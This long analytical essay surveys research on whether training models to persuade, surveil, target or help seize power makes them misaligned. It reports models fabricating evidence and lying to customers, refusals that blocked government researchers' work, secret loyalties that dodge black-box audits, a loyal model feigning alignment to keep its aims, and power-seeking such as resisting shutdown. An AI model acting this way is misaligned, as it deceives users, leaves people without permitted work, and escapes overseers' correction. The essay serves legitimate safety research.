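El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to persuade an audience in situations closer to ordinary business. A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two drafts, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning draft. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each draft. GPT-4o then compared new messages with the source material and marked the harmful ones.

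The table shows how often it found each problem. Where there are two figures after training, they come from the two methods.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9–30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5–25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
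| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.7–1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |

The rates mostly rose, though from low levels. The most striking figure in El and Zou's summary, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from roughly 17 false posts to 49 among about 1,000. Their summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from the Llama model and the rise from Qwen.

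A short calculation shows how choosing the more popular draft can make a model less honest. Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain a false claim, and *w* the chance that a false draft beats an honest one. The share of false drafts among the winners is

$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\,w$$

If false drafts beat honest ones half the time, *q′* equals *q* and nothing changes. If they win more often, the training data contains more falsehood than the model's own writing did, even if every listener thinks they are choosing the better message. If they win less often, training makes the model more honest. That might explain why the Llama model posted less disinformation after training, though El and Zou didn't measure how often false drafts beat honest ones.

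Under this formula, one round of selection can at most roughly double a small *q*. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by more than that, so fine-tuning may have made it more common than it was in the winning drafts. With so few false posts, the excess could also be due to chance.

El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants read two product descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The model's skill therefore carried over to people to some extent, but this test didn't measure whether the false claims persuaded them.

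### Less accurate without any change of values

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three persuasion experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues and reported their views on a 100-point scale before and after.

One method used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the speaking model wrote at least 12 replies and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two openly available Llama models. Instructing models to offer facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the training and prompting methods that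 made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate.

Picking the best of 12 replies or adding an instruction doesn't change the speaking model's parameters, so the drop in accuracy can't come from new values in that model. A model pushed to supply many facts may run out of reliable ones, and selecting for persuasion doesn't favor the true ones. Some of the dishonesty in the training experiments could have the same cause. However, the prosecutor models also invented more in tasks without a reward, so training had also changed the models themselves.

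### Training that didn't increase lying

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that separates lying from ignorance more strictly. The model works in customer service for a company that would rather not pay what it owes. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, and they count a lie only if it answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied to the most suspicious customers in 9% of cases without any instruction to deceive, and in 88% when told to deceive them. The model was able to lie to these customers, but did so much less often when it had only a motive.

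The researchers then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reach the outcome the company preferred. This did not clearly increase lying. When it had a motive to lie, the original model lied in 51% of cases, compared with 52% and 50% after two kinds of fine-tuning and 53% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning towards the outcomes customers were owed reduced the rate to 40%.

The result probably differs from the courtroom one because of how often lying earned a reward. Only about 23% of the original model's lies succeeded when it had a motive to deceive, because customers could look up the policy and often did. The agent could also earn the company's reward without saying anything false, by issuing store credit instead of a refund. Only 10% of the original model's attempts reached the company's preferred outcome, so the reward was rare too. The reinforcement learning lasted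 50 steps, and the margins of error would allow a rise of up to about 10 points. The researchers warn that other training might still increase lying.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the house-selling task that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. Its deception score measures how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs were after the conversation. Training a Llama model only to succeed at the task changed its deception score little, from 0.42 to 0.44. But its success score fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the result is weak evidence about what successful training would do. Training against false beliefs reduced the deception score to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the company's standard chat version, but success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

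### A winning tactic or a changed value

The prosecutor models invented evidence despite an instruction to be honest, and their dishonesty carried over to selling houses. Since nobody steered them towards lying, this is a harmful disposition, but it may be a narrow one. All of Wei and colleagues' tests involved persuading someone, so we can't tell from the results whether the models lie only to persuade or have stopped caring about the truth in general.

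Abdulhai and colleagues' tests of ordinary models offer some support for the narrower reading. They compared a pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model with its instruction-tuned version. The tuned version deceived buyers more (a score of 0.67 against 0.20) but misled the nutritionist's patients less (0.33 against 0.52). A general tendency to deceive should have raised both scores. The results may differ because the truth is more useful to a nutritionist than to someone selling a house without a garage.

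On the character account, the training should also change the model more widely, because a prosecutor who fabricates evidence after being told to be honest is a dishonest person, and rewarding this should make the Assistant more like one. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which deceptive behaviour sometimes spread to subjects unrelated to the training, but their own experiment didn't test for this.

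Tasks that involve no persuasion could tell the two apart. The prosecutor model could summarise a document with a missing section, report on a program that failed its checks, or answer the eight standard questions. Testers should compare it with the original model and with a control copy trained on the same trials but scored only for format. If the prosecutor model invented evidence only when it had a case to win, the courtroom training would have taught it a tactic. If it also invented the missing section of the document, it would have become careless with the truth in general. Asking it whether the section was genuine would help show whether it knew it had made the section up.

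Neither result would show that the model wants influence over people. To test for that, testers would have to ask neutral questions, such as a request to explain both sides of a tax proposal, and see whether the model tried to win the user over to a side it hadn't been assigned. That behavior would be closer to a will to dominate than inventing witnesses, however many the model invented. Testers should also ask the same questions in courtroom language to catch conditional misalignment.

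## What happens to a model trained for surveillance or targeting?

The courtroom models learned to invent evidence because their reward depended on what a juror believed. Target recognition models are instead trained on photographs or drone footage that people have labeled, and they score better the more probability they give to the correct label. Nothing in this data gives the model a motive, and the same pictures of vehicles could train a system that picks targets or one that warns pilots away from ambulances.

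The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started with Google in 2017. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, it used convolutional neural networks, which are suited to images, to recognise and classify targets in large amounts of battlefield data. Newer systems such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel draw on more sources, including satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage, so surveillance and targeting increasingly use the same data.

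### Why a classifier has no character to corrupt

Suppose a network classifies vehicles as tanks, trucks or tractors. When shown a tank, it gives those labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training adjusts the parameters until the correct label gets, say, 0.9, which lowers the loss to about 0.11.

This is the same loss that developers use to fine-tune language models, but the network can only produce those three labels, so it can't give hostile advice about a marriage. It also never learned to imitate people by training on novels and forum arguments, so it has no malicious character for training to strengthen. It would not lie or seek power in any situation, no matter how much it trained on tanks.

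The value judgements are in how people use the output. Someone has to decide how sure the system must be before anyone acts on it. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real target, *C* the cost of attacking the wrong thing and *V* the cost of missing a real target. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+V}$$

A commander who thinks a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed target should attack only when the probability that the target is legitimate is at least 0.9. One who thinks the two errors are equally bad will attack at 0.5, and will make many more wrongful attacks with the same network.

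A classifier can still be dangerous because of its mistakes. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn about systems trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Developers who keep adjusting such a system to do well in those tests may make it worse elsewhere without noticing.

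CNAS describes a related failure, in which a system learns the wrong objective. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. A targeting system could similarly learn to pick out something that merely tended to appear beside enemy vehicles in the training pictures, and a more capable version would then find the wrong targets more efficiently. CNAS accurately calls this misalignment, but it is very different from emergent misalignment. The system is wrong about what counts as a target, and that mistake won't make it deceive its operators about something else.

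### What changes when the model can also talk

Armed forces are also adapting general models, which can do many tasks and converse about them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama in the United States and ChatBIT in China among systems for command and targeting. According to their list, which covers public information from 2019 to 2024, developers had demonstrated both systems but had not deployed them.

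A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, one component turns each picture into 256 units, which the language component processes along with the words of the question. Fine-tuning the language component to recognise vehicles changes parameters that also produce the model's advice, stories and refusals, so it could also affect the model's character.

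On the character account, the side effect should be small. A kind analyst and a cruel one would both call a tank a tank, so a correct label is hardly evidence about which of them the Assistant resembles. The military setting might matter more than the label. CNAS points out that fiction is full of military AI turning against its operators, and that such stories in training data can influence how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that pretraining can shape a model's baseline tendencies. But CNAS doesn't offer evidence that vehicle labels, or military work generally, would lead a model to act out those stories.

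### Prejudiced answers about photographs

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, came closer to testing this by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on photographs of faces. They took the photographs from a public collection labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and paired them with loaded questions and racist answers written by other models. In one example, the question was whether a man was likely to be involved in drug cartels, and the answer described him as a cartel enforcer because of his rings and his stare.

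After training on 1,500 such examples, the model answered 250 ordinary questions about everyday pictures and 150 general questions without pictures. A judge model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100. These scores measure how bad the answers were, so they can't be compared with the percentages in earlier experiments. On the picture questions, the original model scored 1.4 and the fine-tuned model scored 70.7. On the questions without pictures, the fine-tuned model scored 41.2.

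The difference between the two tests was even larger after gentler training, in which Gulati and Raval trained a small set of added parameters and varied its size. With the fewest parameters, the model scored 39.1 on the picture questions and 1.2 on the text questions, so a developer who tested it only with text would have thought it was fine. The similarity account would explain this, since a question about a picture resembles the training data in form even when its subject is unrelated, such as a zebra. Anyone adapting a model for targeting should therefore test its general conduct with images as well as text.

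The scores probably exaggerate how malicious the model became. The researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question, although they report the same trends when they averaged the three. They also told the judge to choose the higher score when in doubt. The fine-tuned model responded to one picture by describing an unrelated skydiving scene and got a 95, which may reflect damage to the model more than hostility. Domingues and colleagues count a change as emergent misalignment only if it is more than a loss of ability, and this scoring doesn't clearly separate the two.

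Gulati and Raval report that making only 10% of the training data harmful was enough to raise the score to 39.12, with a margin of 1.51. They give exactly the same score and margin for the run with the fewest added parameters, which seems more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence.

The training data were openly harmful but had little to do with military skill. They resemble an abuse of surveillance, since a bad policing system might infer crime from a person's face and ethnicity. But they couldn't teach a model to identify criminals, because the claims about the people in the photographs were invented. Training on the labels alone would have been much closer to target recognition. The dataset also included a harmless answer for each photograph, but every training mixture in the experiment contained at least 10% harmful data. Training a copy only on the harmless answers would have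 shown how much of the damage came from the racism and how much from further training on pictures.

Later training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the picture score from 70.7 to 40.8. This recovery was much weaker than OpenAI's with GPT-4o, where about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misaligned answers.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

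The main experiment on surveillance and autonomy grew out of a contract dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. He demanded that Anthropic accept this by 27 February. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion, Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

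Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a different statute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear it.

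The dispute was mostly about permission. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and the department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic later resolved the refusal problems that the court cited.

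A capable general model can probably already summarise intercepted messages or work out who knows whom, so an agency could use it for surveillance without further training. Its parameters and dispositions would then stay the same. Its values might change only if someone trained it to refuse less or to do the work better.

### The privacy and autonomy experiment

In March 2026, a group of researchers argued in a forum post that training a model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic prohibited, might also cause emergent misalignment. They tested the idea in a small experiment, which they called a proof of concept.

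The researchers made three datasets, each with 3,000 user questions and answers that were wrong or encouraged bad practice, such as leaving two-factor authentication off. The answers in two datasets eroded privacy, mildly in one and severely in the other. Those in the third encouraged acting autonomously when the risks and rewards were unclear. The researchers generated the answers with a Qwen model whose refusals had been removed, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each dataset.

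Each copy answered open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment, coherence and closeness to the subject of the training data. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was badly aligned, coherent and off that subject. The table also gives a score for harmful content, which did not affect the count.

| Training data | Emergent misalignment | Average alignment (0–100) | Harmful content (0–100) |
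|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25% | 74.1 | 4.8 |
| Mild erosion of privacy | 0.25% | 79.0 | 3.3 |
| Severe erosion of privacy | 11.25% | 55.0 | 14.4 |
| Rash autonomy | 0.00% | 74.3 | 4.2 |

The severe privacy data clearly changed the model. The other two datasets had no visible effect, and the model trained on mild privacy erosion scored slightly better for alignment than the original. All four rates are multiples of 0.25%, as they would be if each copy gave 400 answers. If so, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%.

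### Does the result apply to surveillance?

The researchers trained a model to give users bad advice about their own privacy, and concluded that fine-tuning a model for mass surveillance could lead to emergent misalignment. Their data don't show this, because the model never learned to watch anyone. Telling someone to leave their accounts unprotected is careless or hostile towards the person asking for help, as reckless medical advice is. By contrast, an analyst who finds a wanted man in camera footage is helping the person who asked, even if the system as a whole violates other people's rights.

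The researchers' model came from the collection of models in *Alignment Pretraining*. All four main models in that collection, including one that pretraining had made better aligned, became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. The 11.25% therefore looks like the familiar effect of bad advice in a new subject. The comparison also makes it less likely that the rash-autonomy result occurred because the model resists emergent misalignment.

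The model's small size makes it harder to extend the result to the systems that governments buy. Larger models were generally more affected by training on insecure code, so the result may understate the risk. But small models become misaligned easily when trained on bad advice, so it may not. Without a larger model trained on the same data, there is little reason to favor either possibility.

Excluding answers close to the subject of the training data is reasonable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* uses a similar exclusion, because a model that has learned risky financial advice will naturally recommend risky investments when someone asks how to make money fast. But the exclusion here would also leave out a wish to build a network that tracks all humans, since that is close to the subject of privacy. For anyone worried about surveillance, that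 would be one of the most alarming answers the model could give, so the researchers should have reported such answers separately.

The autonomy data was fairly far removed from weapons. The researchers chose general autonomy because they understood Anthropic to be concerned about the reliability of autonomous weapons, not the use of force. They also thought stories about AI misusing weapons were already common in pretraining data, so weapon-specific training would add little. This second assumption could be wrong in either direction, as they partly acknowledged. Their findings don't support their claim about autonomous weapons or show that training a model to operate one would be safe.

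### Deception and force only when authorised

Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but CNAS argues that national security work regularly requires the opposite, such as withholding information from people without clearance, deceiving an enemy, or using force against selected targets. A model would have to do these things when authorised and avoid them everywhere else, as armed forces already expect of their personnel. CNAS considers this much harder than ordinary alignment.

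A model might fail at this in two ways, and a little notation helps to separate them. Let *d* be the rate at which it deceives when it believes deception is authorised. Let *e* be the chance that it mistakes an unauthorised situation for an authorised one, and *b* the rate at which it deceives even when it knows that it has no authority. Its overall rate of deception in unauthorised situations is then

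$$e\,d + (1-e)\,b$$

Suppose a model deceives in half of the situations it classifies as authorised, never deceives in those it classifies as unauthorised, and mistakes 2% of unauthorised situations for authorised ones. It will still deceive in 1% of unauthorised situations. This is an error of recognition, like mistaking a tractor for a tank. The context confusion that Bakman and colleagues found fits this pattern, since their models carried conduct from settings where it was proper into settings where it wasn't. If military training had corrupted the model's character, the model would also deceive in situations it classified as unauthorised.

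Testers could separate *e* from *b* by varying how clear it is that deception is unauthorized. When nobody could reasonably think deception was allowed, *e* should be close to zero, so any deception would mostly reflect *b*. Adding forged or ambiguous orders would then show how easily the model is misled. The remedies also differ, because better examples of invalid orders might lower *e* without much reducing a general willingness to deceive.

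People also misjudge who has authority, but they can often phone a superior or look for someone they know, while a model may have only the text it is given. An enemy can write that text. CNAS expects adversaries to try to disrupt military AI in unfamiliar situations, where hidden faults are more likely to appear. CNAS also worries about subtler failures, such as a model inappropriately reporting its operators to outsiders or storing passwords to keep its access.

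These are plausible risks, but CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done only limited work on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. It recommends testing models in realistic copies of national security systems, as cyber specialists already do with practice networks. Its argument also applies much less to recognition than to planning or negotiation, because a model that labels vehicles doesn't need to deceive anyone or keep a secret.

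### The recognition skill itself

Training the ordinary classifiers used in targeting raises little concern about changed values, because they have no wider character for the training to alter. They can still be wrong, and people can still use them badly.

There is little evidence about general models. Gulati and Raval trained on made-up racist content and the forum researchers on bad advice, so neither experiment trained a model to recognise or track people accurately. EdgeRunner's models were trained on real military material, but the published tests mostly measured refusals and accuracy. If a developer trained a general model only on correct labels, the character account predicts that its values would change little, while the erosion account predicts that its refusals would weaken somewhat. Neither prediction has been tested on models trained to recognise or track people.

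Training a model to surveil people may be riskier than training it to recognize vehicles, because the correct answer is often unknown. A photograph usually shows whether a vehicle is a tank, but an agency may never learn whether someone it flagged was planning an attack. If the developer rewards the model when an analyst accepts its assessment, the score again depends on what someone believes. CNAS describes a robotic arm that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, because this looked like grasping to the people judging it. A surveillance model could similarly learn to make its suspicions convincing, and, like the prosecutor, it might do so most easily by inventing evidence.

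## Would a project seeking domination need to train a will to dominate?

A government with a surveillance system like those in the previous section could turn it on political opponents without retraining it. But seizing a country also takes planning, secrecy and a way to keep power afterwards, and a model might do that work badly unless it was disposed to pursue the goal. Researchers have studied this question mostly through scenarios and arguments, along with a few small experiments on loyalty.

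### What such a project would ask of its models

The fullest list of tasks comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. It assumes systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025, existing models were far from having these abilities. Nobody has an army of robots yet, but models' cyber skills have improved quickly since then.

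Forethought describes several ways AI could raise the risk. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone, which it calls singular loyalty. A company head or a foreign government could have a model built to serve them secretly. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else. Exclusive access does not require the model to have any special character.

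The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenarios, tells one such story. The head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. He has private, unlogged access to a helpful-only model, and copies of it secretly retrain the company's next model to serve him. That model passes its loyalty to its successor, which advises the government, improves the man's public image and quietly undermines his rivals. He ends up ruling from behind an ineffectual president.

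Members of the group guess that the chance of a company head using AI to become a dictator is between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems don't themselves take over. For their story, they also assume that developers can give a model the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. They acknowledge some tension between these assumptions.

The tasks in the table come from these two sources. The entries are inferences from the definitions of skill, permission, loyalty and will to dominate, and nobody has tested them.

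| Task | Skill | Permission | Loyalty | Will to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Yes | Sometimes, since much of it resembles lawful defence work | Only if colleagues could stop or expose the work | No |
| Strategy | Yes | For openly illegal plans | If the same model also advises rivals | No |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Not if the leaders run the model themselves | No |
| Persuasion | Yes | For disinformation, less often for ordinary campaigning | If the model must favour a leader while talking to the public | No |
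| Surveillance | Yes | When the targets are plainly political | If officials could redirect or expose it | No |
| Repression by force | Yes | Yes | Yes, where others could countermand the orders | Disputed for long operations without supervision |

### The case that skill and permission mostly suffice

The model that starts the takeover in the OpenBrain story has no loyalty to the company's head and would do the same for anyone with his access. It needs skill at AI research and a willingness to carry out his request, and he supplies the aim.

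Rulers have always supplied the aims and relied on other people to carry them out. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power. A little arithmetic shows how strong this check can be. If a plot needs *n* people, and each independently refuses or reports it with probability *r*, the chance that nobody does is

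$$(1-r)^n$$

If a plot needs 200 people and each independently has a 2% chance of stopping it, the plot has less than a 2% chance of getting past all of them. With five people, the chance is about 90%. An AI system that does the work of the other 195 is therefore very valuable to a plotter, even if it has no ambitions of its own. The project wouldn't have to automate a whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

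Developers may also get obedience by default. Forethought notes that present military AI systems only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping them within the law. A system that refused a general's illegal order would need extra training, and the army would have to be willing to trust its judgement.

Political skills have lawful uses too, such as planning a lobbying campaign. Governments also have legal powers that they rarely use in full because they lack staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. A model might check tax returns accurately and honestly while an official decides whose returns it sees, so its training would not have to mention domination.

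A leader also has a selfish reason to avoid a model with a will to dominate, since it would be a rival. Suppose a project succeeds with probability *p*₀ using an obedient model and with a higher probability *p*₁ using one that seeks control for itself, but the ambitious model then keeps the power with probability *q*. The leader does better with the obedient model whenever

$$q > 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

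If a model's ambition raised a project's chance of success from 30% to 40%, a risk of betrayal above 25% would outweigh the gain. These figures are invented, and a leader would struggle to estimate the real risk. Forethought thinks people are less likely to stage a coup with systems that are obviously misaligned. They might still use a system that hid its misalignment, and the coup might succeed until the system took power for itself.

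The evidence for this case is indirect. The experiments on refusals showed that models can become much more compliant without becoming broadly hostile, which suggests that a project could train a model to go along with harmful requests without also making it malicious. The experiments don't show whether that obedience would last through a real seizure of power, so that question rests on argument.

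### Obedience to anyone and loyalty to one person

A model that obeys anyone is safe for a leader only if the leader controls who can use it. For example, a police system that follows every authorised officer will also follow one who wants to arrest the leader.

One solution is to restrict access, and another is to make the model stop refusing when it is given a password. *Secretly loyal AIs* excludes password-triggered models from its definition of secret loyalty, because the password only removes refusals for whoever knows it. A secretly loyal model might scheme for its principal, or behave well in one setting and harmfully in another depending on subtle cues. A leader with access to the model may need only the password, but getting help from a model that other people are running requires loyalty.

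An AI that places one person above the law already has a harmful disposition, which is a serious objection to the claim that skill is enough. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since the public and other institutions will press for systems that follow the law. But in its scenarios, such a disposition could arise without anyone setting out to create it. In one, an army trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which takes priority, and in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders. In another, a company trains a model to follow any legal instruction and rejects further ethical limits. The model later agrees to put secret loyalties into its successors, because this is unethical but not illegal.

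We can therefore accept the objection without concluding that the project needs to train a will to dominate into its robots. The robots put one man's orders above the law, but they would also stand down if he told them to.

### What experiments on loyalty have found

If loyalty came automatically with skill, a project wouldn't have to train it. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, for lawful loyalty. The models they tested act for a person, such as someone renting a flat, and deal with another party whose interests conflict with that person's. A loyal agent should withhold private facts that the other side could exploit and ignore planted claims when making decisions. During one rental negotiation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget.

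The researchers measured how much of the private information another model could recover from each reply, giving more weight to the more damaging facts. A small Qwen model leaked 57.7% before training and 19.0% after reinforcement learning that penalised leaks. Training the same model in mathematics did not have this effect. One version got better at mathematics but worse at both parts of loyalty, which are protecting its user's interests in conversation and resisting manipulation. Another got slightly better at the first but much worse at the second. Training on stories brought no consistent improvement either.

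The result suggests that some kinds of loyalty need their own training, though a more capable model may acquire some of this discretion in other ways. GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% without the researchers' loyalty training. Huang and colleagues left out cases where the law requires disclosure, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would break the law for its user. At most 3.1% of the sampled replies contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

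In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied whether testers could detect a harmful loyalty. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users, in a narrow set of conversations, to commit extreme acts that would help one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. The models' ordinary replies stayed close to those of the originals.

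This is the most direct evidence that a harmful loyalty can stay narrow. However, in one variant of the medium-sized model, the loyalty also appeared in about a fifth of the conversations about other politicians, mostly those who resembled the intended one. Testers who didn't know which politician the model served couldn't reliably tell it from an ordinary model by questioning it, but checking the training data worked better.

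The loyalty in this experiment was also much simpler than the one in the OpenBrain story. Encouraging a user in a particular kind of conversation needs no planning, whereas OpenBrain's model looks for ways to help its master and chooses when to act. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, it is an open question whether current methods can build a model that decides for itself when to act and what to do. Even the narrow loyalty took much longer to train than a fixed response to a fixed trigger. A commenter on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* similarly suspects that teaching a model to pursue someone's goals takes substantially more data than teaching it a simple trigger.

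### Loyalty that has to last

Developers keep training their models, and later training could gradually remove a secret loyalty. An essay on the LessWrong forum, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that a model given such a loyalty partway through training would therefore have to protect it from its developers, perhaps by pretending to share their aims when it thought they were trying to remove the loyalty.

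The separation between loyalty and a will to dominate is weaker if a loyal model deceives its developers to keep its aims. It then behaves towards them much as an ambitious model would, even though it acts for somebody else. The two would behave differently only if the principal asked for control to be given up. A project could try to avoid the problem by training in the loyalty last, but companies continue to update models after release.

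The same essay considers whether training for a narrow loyalty might teach something broader. A model trained to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects might end up supporting authoritarian regimes in general, or behaving badly in many settings. The essay finds little evidence so far that such side effects would stop an attacker, and cites the experiment on Qwen models. The variant that served similar politicians is a small sign that a narrow loyalty can broaden, though it was a 7-billion-parameter model given unusually simple training.

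Secret loyalty may still be easier to detect than a will to dominate, because testers can list the people a model might secretly serve and test for each one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* estimates that the list would have about 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 if it included everyone at the leading companies with the necessary access. Testers have no such list for a model that wants control for itself. Models from different companies are also unlikely to serve the same person, so testers can use them to check one another's work. That protection would disappear if one company pulled far ahead, which the author thinks more likely than not. It would also do little against open loyalty, which the essay leaves to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny. A government seeking domination would presumably try to weaken all three.

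### Orders with no innocent reading

Much of the case that training skills alone would be enough rests on work that a decent person might also do, but hunting dissidents is not such work. Finding everyone who attended a protest and ranking them for arrest seems incompatible with a benign character, and a model that does it well every day may come to resemble the people who usually do this.

One reply is that the person giving the order chooses how to describe it. They can call the protesters extremists or foreign agents and present matching their faces as a police investigation. Forethought expects that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to support a coup. It also notes that some misuse might be detectable only across many sessions, so a model that processes one name or photograph at a time may never detect the purpose of the work.

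A capable model might recognise the pattern anyway and refuse. The project would then have to remove the model's refusals, which is again a matter of permission. The project might not need to train the model on examples of repression, since a general model may already have the skills.

If the project trained on openly repressive examples, the character account predicts more damage than from authorised hacking exercises, since fewer decent people would give those answers. No published experiment seems to have tried this. The closest, on privacy, used bad advice to users. Even if the prediction is right, the resulting hostility would be a side effect of the training, and possibly an unwelcome one, because a model that insulted its operators or praised dictators in ordinary conversation would be harder to deploy quietly.

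### Long operations without orders

No set of instructions covers everything that might happen. A force of robots that lost contact with its commander would have to work out what the commander would have wanted, and a regime that lasted for decades would face situations its founders never imagined. On this argument, a model that held the aim itself would keep pursuing it in such cases, while one that only carried out instructions would stop or drift.

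The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that a project seeking domination would not need to train a will to dominate, because the agents persisted without seeming to care about power for its own sake. But they also did a great deal that their owner had never asked for, and such a project would need agents that are obedient as well as persistent.

Forethought warns that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Once the leader dies, nobody can order a loyal system to stop, so the people living under it would have no practical way to distinguish loyalty from a will to dominate.

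A project that aimed only to seize power could probably do so with a model that had the necessary skills, was permitted to use them, and was somewhat loyal to the project. A project that wanted its rule to continue after its leaders were gone would need a model that kept pursuing control without new orders. These claims rest on argument alone, since no AI system has seized power or maintained a regime.

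### Why a leader might want a believer

A movement's leaders might prefer a model that believes in their doctrine to one that only obeys them, because it would argue for the doctrine in every conversation and apply it to new situations without being told to.

A model doesn't have to believe a message to make it persuasive. In the persuasion experiments, researchers trained models to argue for whichever side they were given. A model committed first to a dictator's doctrine might also turn against him if it decided he had betrayed the doctrine, so a careful dictator would rather have a system that follows him when he changes his mind.

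Leaders may still carelessly train an ideological model because they think their doctrine is true or because their followers expect it. Such a model would have a will to dominate, as defined here, if its doctrine called for ruling over other people and it pursued that aim without instructions. A domination project might well produce such a model, even though most of the project's work wouldn't require one.

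### Power-seeking that nobody trained

A project might also get a model that seeks power without training it to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand what gaining power would do for those plans. He expects that if such a system acts on a flawed objective, it will by default also seek power in ways its designers didn't intend, because power helps with almost any objective.

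He gives the example of a system meant to send electricity to two towns. If a flaw in its objective makes it supply only one town during storms, people may suffer, but the system isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to disconnect it.

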